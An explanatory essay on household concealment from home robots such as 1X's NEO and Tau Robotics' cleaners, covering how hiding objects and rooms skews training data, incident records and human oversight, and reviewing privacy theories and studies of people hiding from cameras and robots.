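# How Household Concealment from Home Robots Distorts Their Data and Oversight

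## Home robots, what they record, and how people can hide from them

Household concealment is anything people in a home do to keep objects, activities or information from the sensors of a robot working there. Suppose a family has booked a cleaning robot for Saturday morning. Before it arrives, one of them moves the pill bottles, a bank letter and last night's wine glasses from the kitchen counter into a cupboard. Another shuts the door of the bedroom where a teenager is still asleep. The robot then wipes the bare counter, vacuums the hall and leaves.

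People also tidy up before a human cleaner comes, but a robot records video that the company behind it may keep and use for years. Clearing a counter or closing a door changes the training data, the incident record and the live view. The training data, which engineers use to make the robot's next version, show a kitchen with nothing fragile or private in it. The incident record, meaning the stored account of any harm, failure or near miss, can start only where the footage starts, so if a teenager stumbles out of a closed bedroom and trips over the robot, the video shows only the last half-second. Human oversight, meaning a person's ability to see what a robot is doing, judge it and intervene in time, depends on the live view, and a supervisor watching from another building cannot know that someone is asleep behind the door.

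Companies, regulators, hospitals and public databases all keep incident records, and an entry can be based on very little. *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, classifies the launch of one home robot as a privacy hazard but reports no actual harm.

Researchers have measured hiding, which they call privacy-enhancing behaviour, only in small studies. They mostly infer its effects on robot data from statistics and from neighbouring fields. The Saturday scene is an illustration, and its three consequences are inferences from how the machines work.

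### From a home visit to a new policy

A home robot is an embodied AI agent, an AI system that senses and acts through a physical body. Its makers want recordings from real homes because they have few other sources of training data. Language models learned from the large supply of text on the web, but no comparable supply of data exists for housework, as the investor Pebblebed points out in *Tau Robotics*. Existing robot datasets often cover a single environment or a small range of tasks. Homes also vary in ways that simulators reproduce badly. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), gives the examples of a cat asleep on a keyboard and cups moved to a different cupboard overnight.

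In robotics, a "policy" is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into actions, not a company's privacy policy. Turning a home visit into a new policy takes several steps, and material can drop out at each one.

The robot first senses the home. Its cameras record video, while other sensors log the state of its own body, such as joint positions, forces and balance. The household has the most power at this step, because anything the cameras never capture is missing from every later step and can't be recovered.

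Some home robots also record an operator's commands. 1X's humanoid NEO and the cleaning robots of Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, both rely on teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere controls the robot and sees through its cameras. The commands matter as much as the pictures because the learning software uses them to learn what a competent person did in that situation. Operators can also quietly keep things out of the recording by steering around a half-open door or turning the robot's head away from someone in a bathrobe.

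The company then stores the video with the commands and body readings. At this stage, software can blur faces, staff can delete files, and customers can ask for deletion.

Engineers rarely train on all the recordings they store. In *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior*, an older post about its methods, 1X ranked the quality of data above its quantity, and both above algorithms. A team with that ranking has good reason to discard messy recordings. If a resident holds up a hand to the camera and the operator stops halfway through wiping a counter, the clip is a poor example of the task and would probably be among the first discarded. That it would be discarded is a plausible guess about practice.

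The remaining recordings are used for imitation learning, which trains a policy on recordings of people or operators doing a task. For each recorded instant, the software takes the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, and a written instruction such as "wipe the counter", and computes a movement. It compares this with the movement the operator actually made and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference, repeating the process over a very large number of instants. Models that compute movements directly from images and an instruction are called vision-language-action models. The procedure does not give the model the reason a counter was bare.

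The company installs the resulting policy on its robots, which go into more homes and make more recordings. One family's tidying could therefore, in principle, affect how a robot behaves in a stranger's kitchen. The size of the effect depends partly on how much else went into the training. Tau's research, by Pebblebed's account, also includes simulation and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. 1X also gathers data from robots that stock parts for assembly workers in its own factory. A pill bottle missing from one visit makes very little difference to such a mixture, but a kind of object missing from nearly every visit could have a larger effect.

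### NEO: promises made before delivery

NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. It has two wide-angle fisheye cameras and microphones that detect the direction of a sound, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). At launch, the company said NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day.

For harder chores, 1X offers what it calls Expert Mode. The owner picks a task and a time in an app, and a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset then connects to the robot and does the job with the robot's hands. The session becomes a training example. 1X has been open about how much it relies on this arrangement. Fortune (2025) noted that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. Компьютерра adds that the first buyers must agree to let an employee see them and their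 home through the cameras.

1X lets an operator connect only with the owner's permission and during the agreed hours, and a ring of light on the robot's head shows when a session is running. Owners can also set off-limits zones. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the company promises to blur the face of anyone who does not want to appear on video.

Accounts of NEO's off-limits zones differ. The Robot Report described them as places where the robot will never go, while Ynetnews described them as rooms it may not enter under remote control. If Ynetnews is right, NEO could still walk into an off-limits bedroom with its cameras on when it acts by itself. Blurring protects a resident from the operator only if it happens before the operator sees the picture. If it happens later, it protects the resident only from people who look at the stored copy.

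1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated one day before preorders opened for NEO, has no clause on camera footage or teleoperation. It covers the data a web shop would handle, such as contact details, payments and cookies, and gives general criteria for storage but no fixed period. 1X may well set out NEO's terms in an agreement with buyers, but the public has only the promises made at launch, as reported by journalists.

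Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, said, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports a milder version of this view, in which privacy is a sliding scale of permissions and the robot works better the more privacy the owner gives up. By the company's own account, then, an owner who hides things is choosing a somewhat worse robot.

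Customers have had little chance to make that choice. 1X opened preorders for NEO on 28 October 2025, and within five days customers had reserved all 10,000 robots it could produce in the next year. In April 2026 1X repeated that the first units would ship that year, warned that some customers would wait longer, and said that the robots then leaving the factory were going mainly to its own staff, partly for testing in homes. On 3 November 2026 the technology journalist Koetsier still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) and cited the chief executive's promise of home deliveries within the year. Early NEO home recordings therefore probably come largely from the homes of 1X employees, who may trust the company more than customers would but may also be less willing to let a colleague see their bathroom.

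### Tau Robotics: recording as a condition of service

Tau's robots, by contrast, were already working in customers' homes in the summer of 2026. The company opened its cleaning service to the public in late July, by invitation and only in San Francisco, at $30 for a one-hour visit. Tau told the local television station KTVU that it had eight humanoids, most of them used for development. Staff bring the robot to the door, and a trained operator at another site controls it with help from AI.

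Tau has published far more detailed terms than 1X, and KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes them at length. Cameras on the robot's head and both wrists give a continuous first-person view of the home. The wrist cameras go wherever the hands go and can see behind objects, which matters to anyone deciding what to put away. Tau has disabled the microphones, so the operator can speak to the customer through a loudspeaker but cannot hear a reply.

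Customers cannot decline the recording. Tau describes the video as the training data itself rather than a by-product of the cleaning, and says "there is no separate, sanitized copy." It does not blur faces before training, but promises not to run facial recognition or match faces between visits.

The customer controls where the robot goes. It stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in when booking, and the customer can mark any other room, area or object as off-limits. The operator receives these instructions before the visit. Because the robot stays out of bedrooms by default, the family in the opening scene would not have needed to shut the bedroom door to keep the room hidden.

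Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. If the request arrives after the video has entered the training pipeline, Tau cannot remove an individual visit or "un-train" a finished model, but it promises not to use the footage again. Tau also uses the video to write service records, which it keeps for seven years. These state what the robot cleaned, how long it took and anything that went wrong. A customer who has the video deleted might therefore leave behind a written account of a mishap without the footage that could confirm or correct it.

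The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* reports that the live feed reaches only an operator station inside Tau's facility, but staff can open stored video remotely and an outside labelling company can view it. Tau also logs depth measurements and every movement command the operator sends. It has a perpetual licence to use the footage, even after the customer's account ends. An adult must stay home for the whole visit, and anyone present can stop it at any time, although the customer may then lose the $30.

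### What people hide, and how

A product's terms affect how people hide from it. A household has no reason to whisper around a Tau robot whose microphones are off, but it has some reason to around NEO. It helps to sort concealment by what people hide, because each kind leaves something different in the recording. The examples here are illustrations.

| What people hide | Example | What the recording then holds |
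|---|---|---|
| Objects | Pill bottles go into a drawer | A tidy counter, with no sign that anything stood there |
| Activities | A couple puts off an argument until the robot has gone | An uneventful hour |
| Speech | Someone takes a phone call on the balcony | Silence, or a person walking out of view |
| People | A child spends the morning at a neighbour's | A home that seems to have no children |
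| Whole rooms | The owner marks the study as off-limits | No footage of the study, and possibly a note of the exclusion |

People can hide from home robots in four ways: moving things, covering or switching off sensors, going elsewhere, and using the settings the maker provides. Putting a tea towel over a robot's head is a crude way to cover its sensors and is hard to overlook, because it blacks out the picture and a teleoperated robot cannot do much work until someone takes it off. Tau's customers cannot have their floors cleaned with the cameras off. An adult also has to stay in the home, so they can only go to another room. They can still exclude an area or put things away, and putting things away leaves the least trace of any method.

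A home robot's settings are available mainly to the account holder. A bystander, someone the robot records who did not buy it or accept its terms, usually has no access to the app. Bystanders include children, guests and cleaners. They can leave the room, turn their faces away or ask the owner to intervene, but the company may never learn that they objected to being recorded.

Whether an act counts as concealment depends on its purpose, and people often have more than one. Someone may clear a counter so that the robot can wipe it, and also be glad that the bank letter is out of sight. The robot's footage looks the same whatever the motive, so a researcher who wants to count concealment has to ask people or watch them prepare.

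### Gaps that the household did not make

Much of what is missing from robot data is absent for reasons other than hiding. One is redaction, which is the blurring, masking or deletion of part of a recording during or after capture. When 1X blurs a guest's face, its software removes a detail that the camera picked up, and the company knows about the removal. Deletion at a customer's request is a borderline case between redaction and hiding, because the household makes the decision but the company removes material it already holds.

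Companies also create gaps in the data through the jobs they refuse. Tau's robots skip anything involving medication or cash, as PYMNTS reported in *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, along with ladders and outdoor work. NEO does not pick up hot or sharp things. The absence of pill bottles from Tau's training data could therefore mean that customers put them away or that operators left them alone under a company rule. With better privacy settings, customers might leave the bottles out, but operators would still have to follow the rule.

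Even if nobody hid anything from the robots, their data would not be representative of households anywhere, because the homes belong to invited San Franciscans and people who can spend $20,000 on a robot.

Accidents account for the rest. A connection drops, a battery runs out, or the robot's own arm blocks the view from its head.

### Missing by chance and missing not at random

The harm done by a gap in data depends more on its cause than on its size. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps a paper receipt for every sale, and a leaking pipe ruins one box in ten. If the shopkeeper filled the boxes in no particular order, the ruined receipts are missing by chance, regardless of what people bought. The surviving receipts still give a fair picture of the average sale, though a slightly less precise one.

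If someone weighs themselves every morning except after a big dinner, their log will lack the heavier days and its average will be too low. Continuing this way for years will not correct the error. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. The size of the error depends on how much data is missing and how much it differs from the rest.

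When people hide things from a home robot, they choose them for what they are, so the video leaves out particular kinds of objects and events, such as pill bottles and arguments. This is an inference from the motive for hiding, and it would not hold for a household that put away everything on the counter regardless of what it was.

Omissions are harder to spot in robot footage than in the weight log. Anyone reading the log can see the blank line left by a skipped morning, but a cleared counter appears in the footage as a sharp, complete picture of an empty surface, and the software is trained on that picture as if it showed what kitchens are like. An off-limits room is easier to deal with because the company has the customer's instruction. It could attach that instruction to the footage as a marked gap, a stretch of data labelled as withheld without the withheld content. Better consent settings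 might offer this as one remedy.

Accidental gaps are not always random. Tau's visits last an hour, so the operator may finish early in a neat flat but run out of time in a cluttered one before reaching the last room. That room is then missing from the data because the home was messy, even though nobody hid it.

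## Three views on hiding from a home robot

A family that puts its pill bottles in a drawer before the robot arrives may be withholding information the robot needs, exercising an ordinary freedom, or doing nothing of much importance. Robot makers are the main defenders of the first view, and they want families to leave the home open to the robot. The case for hiding comes largely from psychologists and philosophers of privacy, most of whom wrote before anyone could buy a humanoid robot. The best version of the third view, that hiding hardly matters, combines arguments from several people who each hold only part of it.

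### The open home

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, says a factory yields roughly 20 to 30 hours of useful training data, after which more recording brings no gain, according to TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025). In a factory the same part may arrive in the same bin all day, whereas a kitchen changes between breakfast and lunch. If homes are the one large source of new situations, and a company can learn from them only through recordings, a robot will stop improving when its owners keep their homes out of the recordings.

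Børnich adds an argument about fairness. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Road to VR, that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 does so "because you're okay with that social contract". The buyer gets a robot that works unevenly at first and helps improve it, partly by providing footage. Børnich contrasted a big brother, who monitors people, with a big sister, who helps them, and likened 1X to the sister.

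Børnich treats hiding as choosing a less useful robot, not as doing something wrong. He could make a stronger case against it. 1X trains on recordings from many homes, so an owner who hides a great deal still benefits from what other owners let the cameras see, which is a little like free-riding.

Tau Robotics makes recording compulsory and calls the footage the training data itself, so its customers have less to bargain over. KTVU reported that the company tells them the only way it knows to reach a robot without an operator is "to learn from real work in real homes". The robots will at first learn to imitate people, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, and a robot can learn nothing by imitation about a chore that no operator performed on camera.

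The robots still have much to learn. In November, Dolejš (2026) reported in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that NEO could still do only basic housework on its own. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* goes further than either company, arguing that humanoids will never become practical without plenty of data from every user and every home.

There is also a safety argument for the open home. A policy trained by imitation does best in situations that resemble its recordings. People tend to put away just the things a robot could damage or be dangerous around, such as medicines, and to close the doors of rooms where someone is asleep. If these never appear in the recordings, the robot has no example of an operator slowing down, steering around them or leaving them alone. Sooner or later a customer with a toddler will forget to put away an open pill bottle, and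 that family will face a greater risk because other households hid their medicines from the robot.

Nobody has measured this effect in home robots, and the argument has two gaps. First, a robot needs to see how to handle a hazard as well as the hazard itself. Tau's operators don't handle medication, so footage of a pill bottle would usefully show the robot to leave it alone, but not what to do about pills already on the floor. Second, the footage doesn't have to come from a customer's home, since engineers can put pill bottles in a test kitchen. The argument is strongest for hazards that no engineer would think to stage. TechRadar similarly says that simulated training has helped self-driving cars and early humanoids but has trouble preparing robots for the unexpected.

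### Hiding as the control of a boundary

The social psychologist Irwin Altman developed his theory of privacy in the 1970s by studying how people deal with each other face to face. He defined privacy as "selective control of access to the self". Palen and Dourish (2003) explain how this differs from the older idea of privacy as withdrawal in *Unpacking “Privacy” for a Networked World*. When a person has more or less contact with others than they want at that moment, they adjust it, perhaps by shutting a door, lowering their voice or inviting someone in. Altman counted both too much contact (crowding) and too little (isolation) as failures of privacy, so more privacy is not always better.

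On this account, hiding and opening up are two halves of one process. A family that lets a robot into the kitchen but keeps it out of the bedroom does both. Altman later compared societies with apparently very high and very low privacy and concluded that all regulate it, each by its own means. Nippert-Eng, in *Privacy in the United States*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 74 mostly middle-class and upper-middle-class people, who pursued what she calls "selective disclosure and concealment".

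Such behaviour is very common, even among people who care little about privacy. For *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti asked 60 Americans how they manage what others can learn about them, and listed 77 behaviours, nearly all drawn from the answers. They then showed 255 other people ten randomly chosen behaviours each. On average, people had done 7.7 of the ten at least once, but only 30% of the answers about motive gave privacy as the main reason. Security was the next most common, at 17%. The data are self-reported, were collected online and don't concern robots, but they suggest that a survey asking whether people hide things from a robot "for privacy" would miss much of the hiding.

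Palen and Dourish applied Altman's theory to information technology and found two places where it fits badly. First, computers usually require people to set rules in advance, but people adjust their boundaries from moment to moment. A Tau customer marks rooms as off-limits before the visit, but if a couple starts to argue halfway through, walking into another room is quicker than changing a setting. Second, recording adds a future audience, and people need to know who their audience is to decide sensibly what to withhold. A home robot's recordings may be seen by an operator today, an outside labelling company next month and an engineer next year. A cautious person who can't tell these audiences apart will probably hide whatever the least trusted of them shouldn't see.

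### Information and the setting it came from

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that every setting has norms about what information is appropriate to gather there and how it may be passed on. Someone who breaks either kind of norm violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms or family history with another doctor to help with a diagnosis, but may not share the patient's name.

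The theory would treat a robot differently from a human cleaner even if both saw the same pill bottle on a kitchen counter. A cleaner who dusts around the bottle and says nothing has kept to the norms of the job. A robot's camera records the bottle's label, and the picture may then go to a data-annotation company and into a training set. Someone who hides the bottle from the robot but leaves it out for the cleaner is therefore being consistent.

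Nissenbaum's later work on websites also applies to Børnich's social contract. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that asking people to read a notice and agree to it is basically flawed, because it assumes they can understand everything relevant at the moment they agree. She wanted norms for each setting to limit what companies may collect and share, regardless of what users have agreed to. The flaw looks worse with a robot, because a NEO buyer can't know what a camera will pick up over several years of family life, or which models 1X will train on it.

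Surveys support the idea that people judge the whole route information takes. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) describes a survey of 1,731 American adults on the acceptability of 3,840 information flows, each combining such things as a household device, the information it sends and who receives it. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800, so a robot maker could easily run a similar one before deciding where its robots may send footage.

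The theory is weak here because it depends on settled norms, and people haven't had time to settle any for a robot that cleans the kitchen while a stranger watches through its cameras. It also doesn't excuse every kind of hiding. If a clinic supplies a robot to check that a patient takes their medicine, and the patient hides the untouched pills, the patient may well be violating the norms of medical care.

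### Designing robots around privacy

Some roboticists treat people's wish to hide as a design problem. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, Rueben, Grimm and colleagues (2017) define privacy-sensitive robotics as the study of privacy problems in robotics and how to reduce them. They argue that the field needs experiments with people, and that researchers must break "privacy" into parts small enough to measure before they can test it. The four main branches of their taxonomy cover information about a person, their body and space, their thoughts, and their dealings with others.

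In one of their examples, a person is alone in a room with a PR2 research robot that is staring at them. A researcher could measure modesty by asking how comfortable the person would feel changing their shirt. The person might well be uncomfortable even if the robot stored nothing. Tau's promise not to run facial recognition covers only informational privacy. Some people may therefore keep shutting the bathroom door on a robot however well its maker protects the footage.

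### What people told Bell and colleagues

In *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 potential buyers, all American adults who had owned a smart-home device and used an AI chatbot. The interviews took place online in March and April 2024 and lasted 37 minutes on average. The researchers combined the features of five robots sold on Amazon, including Amazon's own Astro, into one imaginary robot that could recognise faces and voices, map the home and connect to the internet. They told participants that a company was developing it, and revealed the deception after the interview. Participants imagined buying the robot for themselves, a child, an older relative or the whole household, and using it for education, medical care or therapy. The researchers raised privacy and security only in the last part of the interview.

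Nearly all participants raised such concerns before then. About half worried about sound and video recording, but only a few worried about the robot moving around and mapping the home. One of those few imagined it digging through her purse and looking at her credit cards. Most participants had little concern about a robot of their own and much more about one for a child, and one mother worried about the camera catching her daughter getting changed. None mentioned that an AI model might memorise private details from its training data and later expose them, a risk particular to data used the way 1X and Tau use it.

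The interviews support both sides of the argument over hiding. A few participants wanted to cover or unplug the sensors, and one asked for a "kill switch". But participants were more willing to share data that personalised the robot or helped it work, which is close to the trade Børnich offers. One woman found it terrifying how much technology companies know, but gave in and accepted it as "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies", the same phrase Børnich uses.

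Bell and colleagues interviewed people about how they expected to feel about a hypothetical robot. About half of the participants had never heard the term "social robot", most were well educated, and adults spoke on behalf of children and the elderly. The interviews can't show how many people would cover a camera, or whether they would still do it a year later.

### The veto of people who did not buy the robot

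A social contract binds the people who agree to it, but a home robot also records people who haven't agreed. The owner decides to bring it in, but a child can't move out, a live-in carer may need the job, and an overnight guest may not learn about the robot until they see it. If each of these people should have some say over being recorded, and the product gives them none, hiding may be their only way to refuse.

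One of Bell and colleagues' participants said he would be comfortable with a shared robot but that it might make his roommate a little uncomfortable. Frik, Zhan and colleagues point out that protections for smart-home devices rarely take account of bystanders like the roommate. They asked 761 people in the United States to judge situations involving domestic workers, shared housing, a night at a friend's and Airbnb stays. How acceptable people found the sharing of a bystander's data depended partly on who received it and for what purpose. Antti Oulasvirta, a computer scientist at Aalto University in Finland, told CNN that people can ask a nosy neighbour to stop, or close the blinds, but that technology doesn't always give them the chance.

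The argument is weaker where other vetoes exist. Anyone present can stop a Tau visit, and a guest can ask a friend to switch off a NEO. The argument is strongest for people who can't safely ask, such as a cleaner who depends on the owner's goodwill. Hiding is a poor veto, because it protects one person for only a moment.

### Hiding as a minor problem

The economic case for this view infers how much people value privacy from what they do rather than what they tell researchers, an approach economists call revealed preference. In *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein describe and then criticise the argument that people must place a low value on privacy because technologies for sharing information have been enormously successful and technologies for protecting it have not. The rush of preorders for NEO seems to fit this argument, since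 1X had been open about its remote operators.

Another argument is that people get used to being watched and stop hiding, which leaves no gap in the data. Oulasvirta, who led a year-long study of cameras in Helsinki homes, told CNN that even the participants who worried most at first eventually adjusted. CNN's reporter concluded that privacy "may not be so valuable after all". Bob Briscoe, a communications researcher, said people might relax because they have given up privacy countless times and rarely suffered for it. Neither researcher thinks surveillance is harmless; Oulasvirta said it had no reported positive effects, and Briscoe worries about what a future government might do with old records. But those concerns don't affect the argument about data, which applies whether or not people should have stopped hiding.

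The remaining argument is that companies can get the missing data elsewhere. In January 2026 1X announced that NEO could learn from internet video, with fine-tuning on robot recordings, and perform tasks with objects and in places it had never encountered. Børnich said this worked "even without prior examples". Companies can also pay people to record their chores. If web video shows a robot plenty of pill bottles, it matters less that customers put theirs away. 1X's announcement is the best evidence against Børnich's own claim that the product can't improve without customers' data, although NEO still needed human guidance for most chores ten months later.

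The size of Tau's pilot also supports this view. Tau opened it to 1,000 households. If half of them put away their medicines, the other 500 would still leave theirs out, and a robot may need only a few hundred examples of an object to learn to leave it alone. A large gap in the data would remain only if nearly everyone hid the same thing, or if the homes that showed it differed in an important way from those that didn't.

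Evidence on privacy gives reason to doubt the economic argument. In an experiment that Acquisti and colleagues describe, researchers gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the other card gave up $2 for anonymity. Shoppers valued anonymity more when they already had it. A family that has lived with an open robot from the first day might accept terms that it would have refused a week earlier, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what it values.

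People don't always relax with time, either. Acquisti and colleagues also report that over 80% of Facebook profiles in the Carnegie Mellon University network showed a birthday publicly in 2005, and fewer than 20% did in 2011. Over the same years many users told their friends more, which is the kind of adjustment Altman described. Colnago and colleagues suggest that some people may express no concern because they already protect themselves, for example by blocking web trackers. Similarly, a family that always clears the counter before the robot comes could truthfully report having got used to it. A study that measured only their feelings would then record that they were used to the robot, but not that they still routinely hid things from it.

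### Five questions of fact

Experiments won't settle the part of this dispute that is about values, such as whether a teenager has a right to a closed door. The rest depends on five factual questions.

1. **Do people hide much from sensors at home, and do they keep it up?** If most people stop within weeks, the view of hiding as a minor problem gains the most. Lasting concealment would support Altman's idea of a permanent need, and it would also give robot makers a real shortage to complain about.

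2. **Does hiding distort what robots learn?** The case for the open home needs robots to perform worse around things that households hid, and needs other data to be unable to close the gap. If web video, paid recordings or staged kitchens can close it, households can hide at little cost to anyone.

3. **Does hiding distort incident records?** Accidents in which a hidden object or person played a part that investigators couldn't discover would strengthen the safety argument for the open home. If the records are so thin for other reasons that hiding changes little, it is a minor problem here too.

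4. **Can someone supervise a robot that sees only part of a home?** Supervisors who miss dangers behind closed doors would be a reason to open the doors. If a note that someone is asleep inside works as well as a picture, people can keep their boundaries without making the robot less safe.

5. **Can better consent reduce hiding or make the gaps visible?** Success would favour the defenders of hiding, because households could withhold what they liked and engineers would know what was missing. If easy controls lead people to withhold so much that robots stop improving, Børnich's side gains. If hardly anyone uses the controls because hardly anyone cares, hiding was a minor problem all along.

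## Do people hide from sensors in the home, and does it last?

Most of what researchers know about hiding at home comes from asking people about it, but researchers at Indiana University observed it directly. In *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home* (2012), Caine, Šabanović and Carter gave 18 older people a secret to keep from a camera or a robot and recorded what they did to keep it. The session lasted an afternoon at most, so it can't show whether hiding continues over time. Two longer studies, one Finnish and one French, followed people who lived with sensors for months and reached different conclusions.

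### A surprise party in a laboratory house

The Indiana participants were 69 to 88 years old. All were white, lived independently and came from a local retirement community. They did the experiment in a five-room house that the university uses for research on robots and domestic technology, so nobody was hiding anything in their own home.

Each person first named someone who could become their caregiver if they ever needed one, and was to imagine that person watching them through a device. Six people, chosen at random, got a camera on the wall. Another six got a low robot, about 40 centimetres square, which had a webcam on top and stayed in one place. The last six got the same robot, but a research assistant drove it by remote control to follow them around the room.

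The participants then had up to half an hour to prepare a surprise birthday party for the person watching them. Their tasks included phoning a guest, blowing up a balloon, hanging a banner, taking in a flower delivery, icing a cupcake and putting on a T-shirt that read "Happy Birthday". The party gave them a reason to hide what they were doing without the researchers having to film anything truly private.

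Four of the six people with the wall camera hid something, compared with one in six in each of the robot groups. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected a robot that follows people around to keep reminding them that someone is watching.

To hide what they were doing, people covered the camera with a painting or sticky tape, or turned the robot's camera to face the other way. They held the flowers behind their backs, crossed their arms over the writing on the T-shirt and walked backwards. One blew up the balloon behind a chair and left it there until the tape was ready. Another hung the banner in a different room. Three said they had kept their phone calls vague so that the caregiver would learn nothing by listening. Most of the people who hid took between one and five such steps, but two took twelve each. One of those two was the only person in the moving-robot group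 who hid anything.

### How much the numbers can bear

Caine and colleagues pooled the two robot groups and compared four hiders out of six with two out of twelve. They used Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups and gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the device made no difference. They called the difference significant at p = .057, although the usual threshold is .05.

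The figure also comes from a one-sided test, which counts only the splits in which the camera group hides more. A one-sided test makes sense when researchers have predicted that direction, but these researchers had predicted the opposite. Counting the lopsided splits in both directions gives about .11. If one of the four people in the camera group had not hidden, even the one-sided figure would have been about .18.

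The experiment shows that some people hide from a robot when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show that people hide less from robots than from cameras. Its estimate of how many people hide from robots is also imprecise, since a standard 95% confidence interval around two people in twelve runs from about 5% to about 45%.

Of the twelve people who hid nothing, four, all in the robot groups, assumed that the caregiver wouldn't be watching at that moment, for instance because she would already be on her way over. This could explain the whole difference between the robots and the camera, and the researchers said they would look into it. Others never thought of hiding or were busy following instructions. One said the robot "wasn't at the right place" to see, and another had ignored it "as if it wasn't there". In interviews, participants described the robots' job fairly accurately, and one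 compared the stationary robot to Skype. The interviews therefore didn't support another explanation the researchers had considered, that people hadn't realised a robot could watch them.

The overall rate of one in three is hard to apply to ordinary life because the researchers gave people a secret and told them whom to keep it from, which probably raised the rate. But a cupcake is a trivial secret, and someone who doesn't care whether a caregiver sees a balloon may care a great deal about being seen on the toilet.

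The researchers also filmed each session with a second camera, a GoPro. If the participants knew about it, then someone holding flowers behind their back was hiding them from the caregiver but didn't mind being filmed by the university. A home robot has several audiences, which makes it harder to tell whom someone is hiding from.

### What people would rather not do in front of a device

Before the session, the participants rated how comfortable they would be doing various activities at home. Afterwards they rated the same activities again, imagining the device installed there. The average ratings for fifteen activities changed by at least a quarter of a point.

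| Less comfortable with a device | Average drop | More comfortable with a device | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with a partner | 3.4 | Having an argument | 0.72 |
| Physical contact with an intimate partner | 1.9 | Exercising | 0.56 |
| Taking a shower | 1.3 | Dancing around the house | 0.5 |
| Sexual activity alone | 1.2 | Watching any film | 0.39 |
| Personal hygiene | 0.8 | Drinking alcohol | 0.33 |
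| Taking a bath | 0.8 | Expressing political views | 0.33 |
| Doing personal finances | 0.7 | | |
| Having friends over | 0.3 | | |
| Blowing one's nose | 0.3 | | |

The increases on the right-hand side are surprising, since people might be expected to hide an argument from a camera. Caine and colleagues suggest that these activities carry some danger. An argument can raise an older person's blood pressure and dancing can end in a fall, so having someone watching may be reassuring. That explanation fits dancing better than watching a film. The six increases are also small relative to the spread in people's answers, and with 18 participants, none is clearly different from no change. The drops for sex with a partner, intimate contact and showering are large enough to stand out.

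The type of device mattered for only two activities. Comfort with sex fell by 5 points in the camera group and 4.67 in the group with the stationary robot, but by only half a point in the group with the moving one. People with the moving robot also became more comfortable about drinking alcohol, by 1.67 points, while the other groups changed little. The researchers guess that people expected a moving robot to find them if they had drunk too much, and thought they could send it out of the bedroom. With six people per group and so many activities tested, either result could be due to chance.

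If the guess about the bedroom is right, though, comfort with the robot is a poor sign that people aren't hiding from it. A couple who feel at ease because they can send the robot away will still send it away, and its recording will lack whatever happens next.

### A year among cameras in Helsinki

The year-long Helsinki study is the usual evidence that people get used to cameras at home. In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) put video cameras with microphones in ten volunteer households. They also logged what people did on their computers, phones, televisions and wireless networks, and when they used customer cards in shops. The sensors recorded the participants' real lives rather than staged activities.

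Twelve people took part, seven men and five women. Most were in their twenties, and one was 60. They filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews at six and twelve months. The surveillance annoyed, worried or angered all but one of them, according to Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). On a standard scale, the surveillance did not harm their mental health as severely as depression or alcoholism would. One household dropped out after six months because it found the loss of privacy and anonymity unbearable.

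The participants particularly disliked the cameras capturing nudity, sex and their physical appearance. To the researchers' surprise, the participants found computer logging just as disturbing, partly because it took away the anonymity of their conversations. CNN reported that their biggest worry about the video was that someone would show it in public, perhaps after editing it to misrepresent them. They least wanted the authorities, their friends or their employers to see it.

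Eleven of the twelve changed their behaviour to control what the system picked up. Some hid activities from the sensors. Others did them outside the home, for example by going to an internet café to search the web. A few gave up a favourite activity altogether. If someone stops dancing in the kitchen, the footage is an accurate record of the evening, but it doesn't show how that person lived before the cameras came.

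### Getting used to cameras by avoiding them

After about three months, the participants' reactions levelled off. By the end, ten of the twelve said they had got used to the lack of privacy. If that means they stopped hiding, a robot maker only has to wait a few months for normal behaviour to return.

Of the twelve participants, eleven changed their behaviour and ten got used to the surveillance, so at least nine did both. The researchers thought people got used to it because they had changed their behaviour. They attributed the plateau to what they call behavioural regulation of privacy, meaning that by month nine people had learned to keep the intrusion at a level they could tolerate, for example by choosing where to undress.

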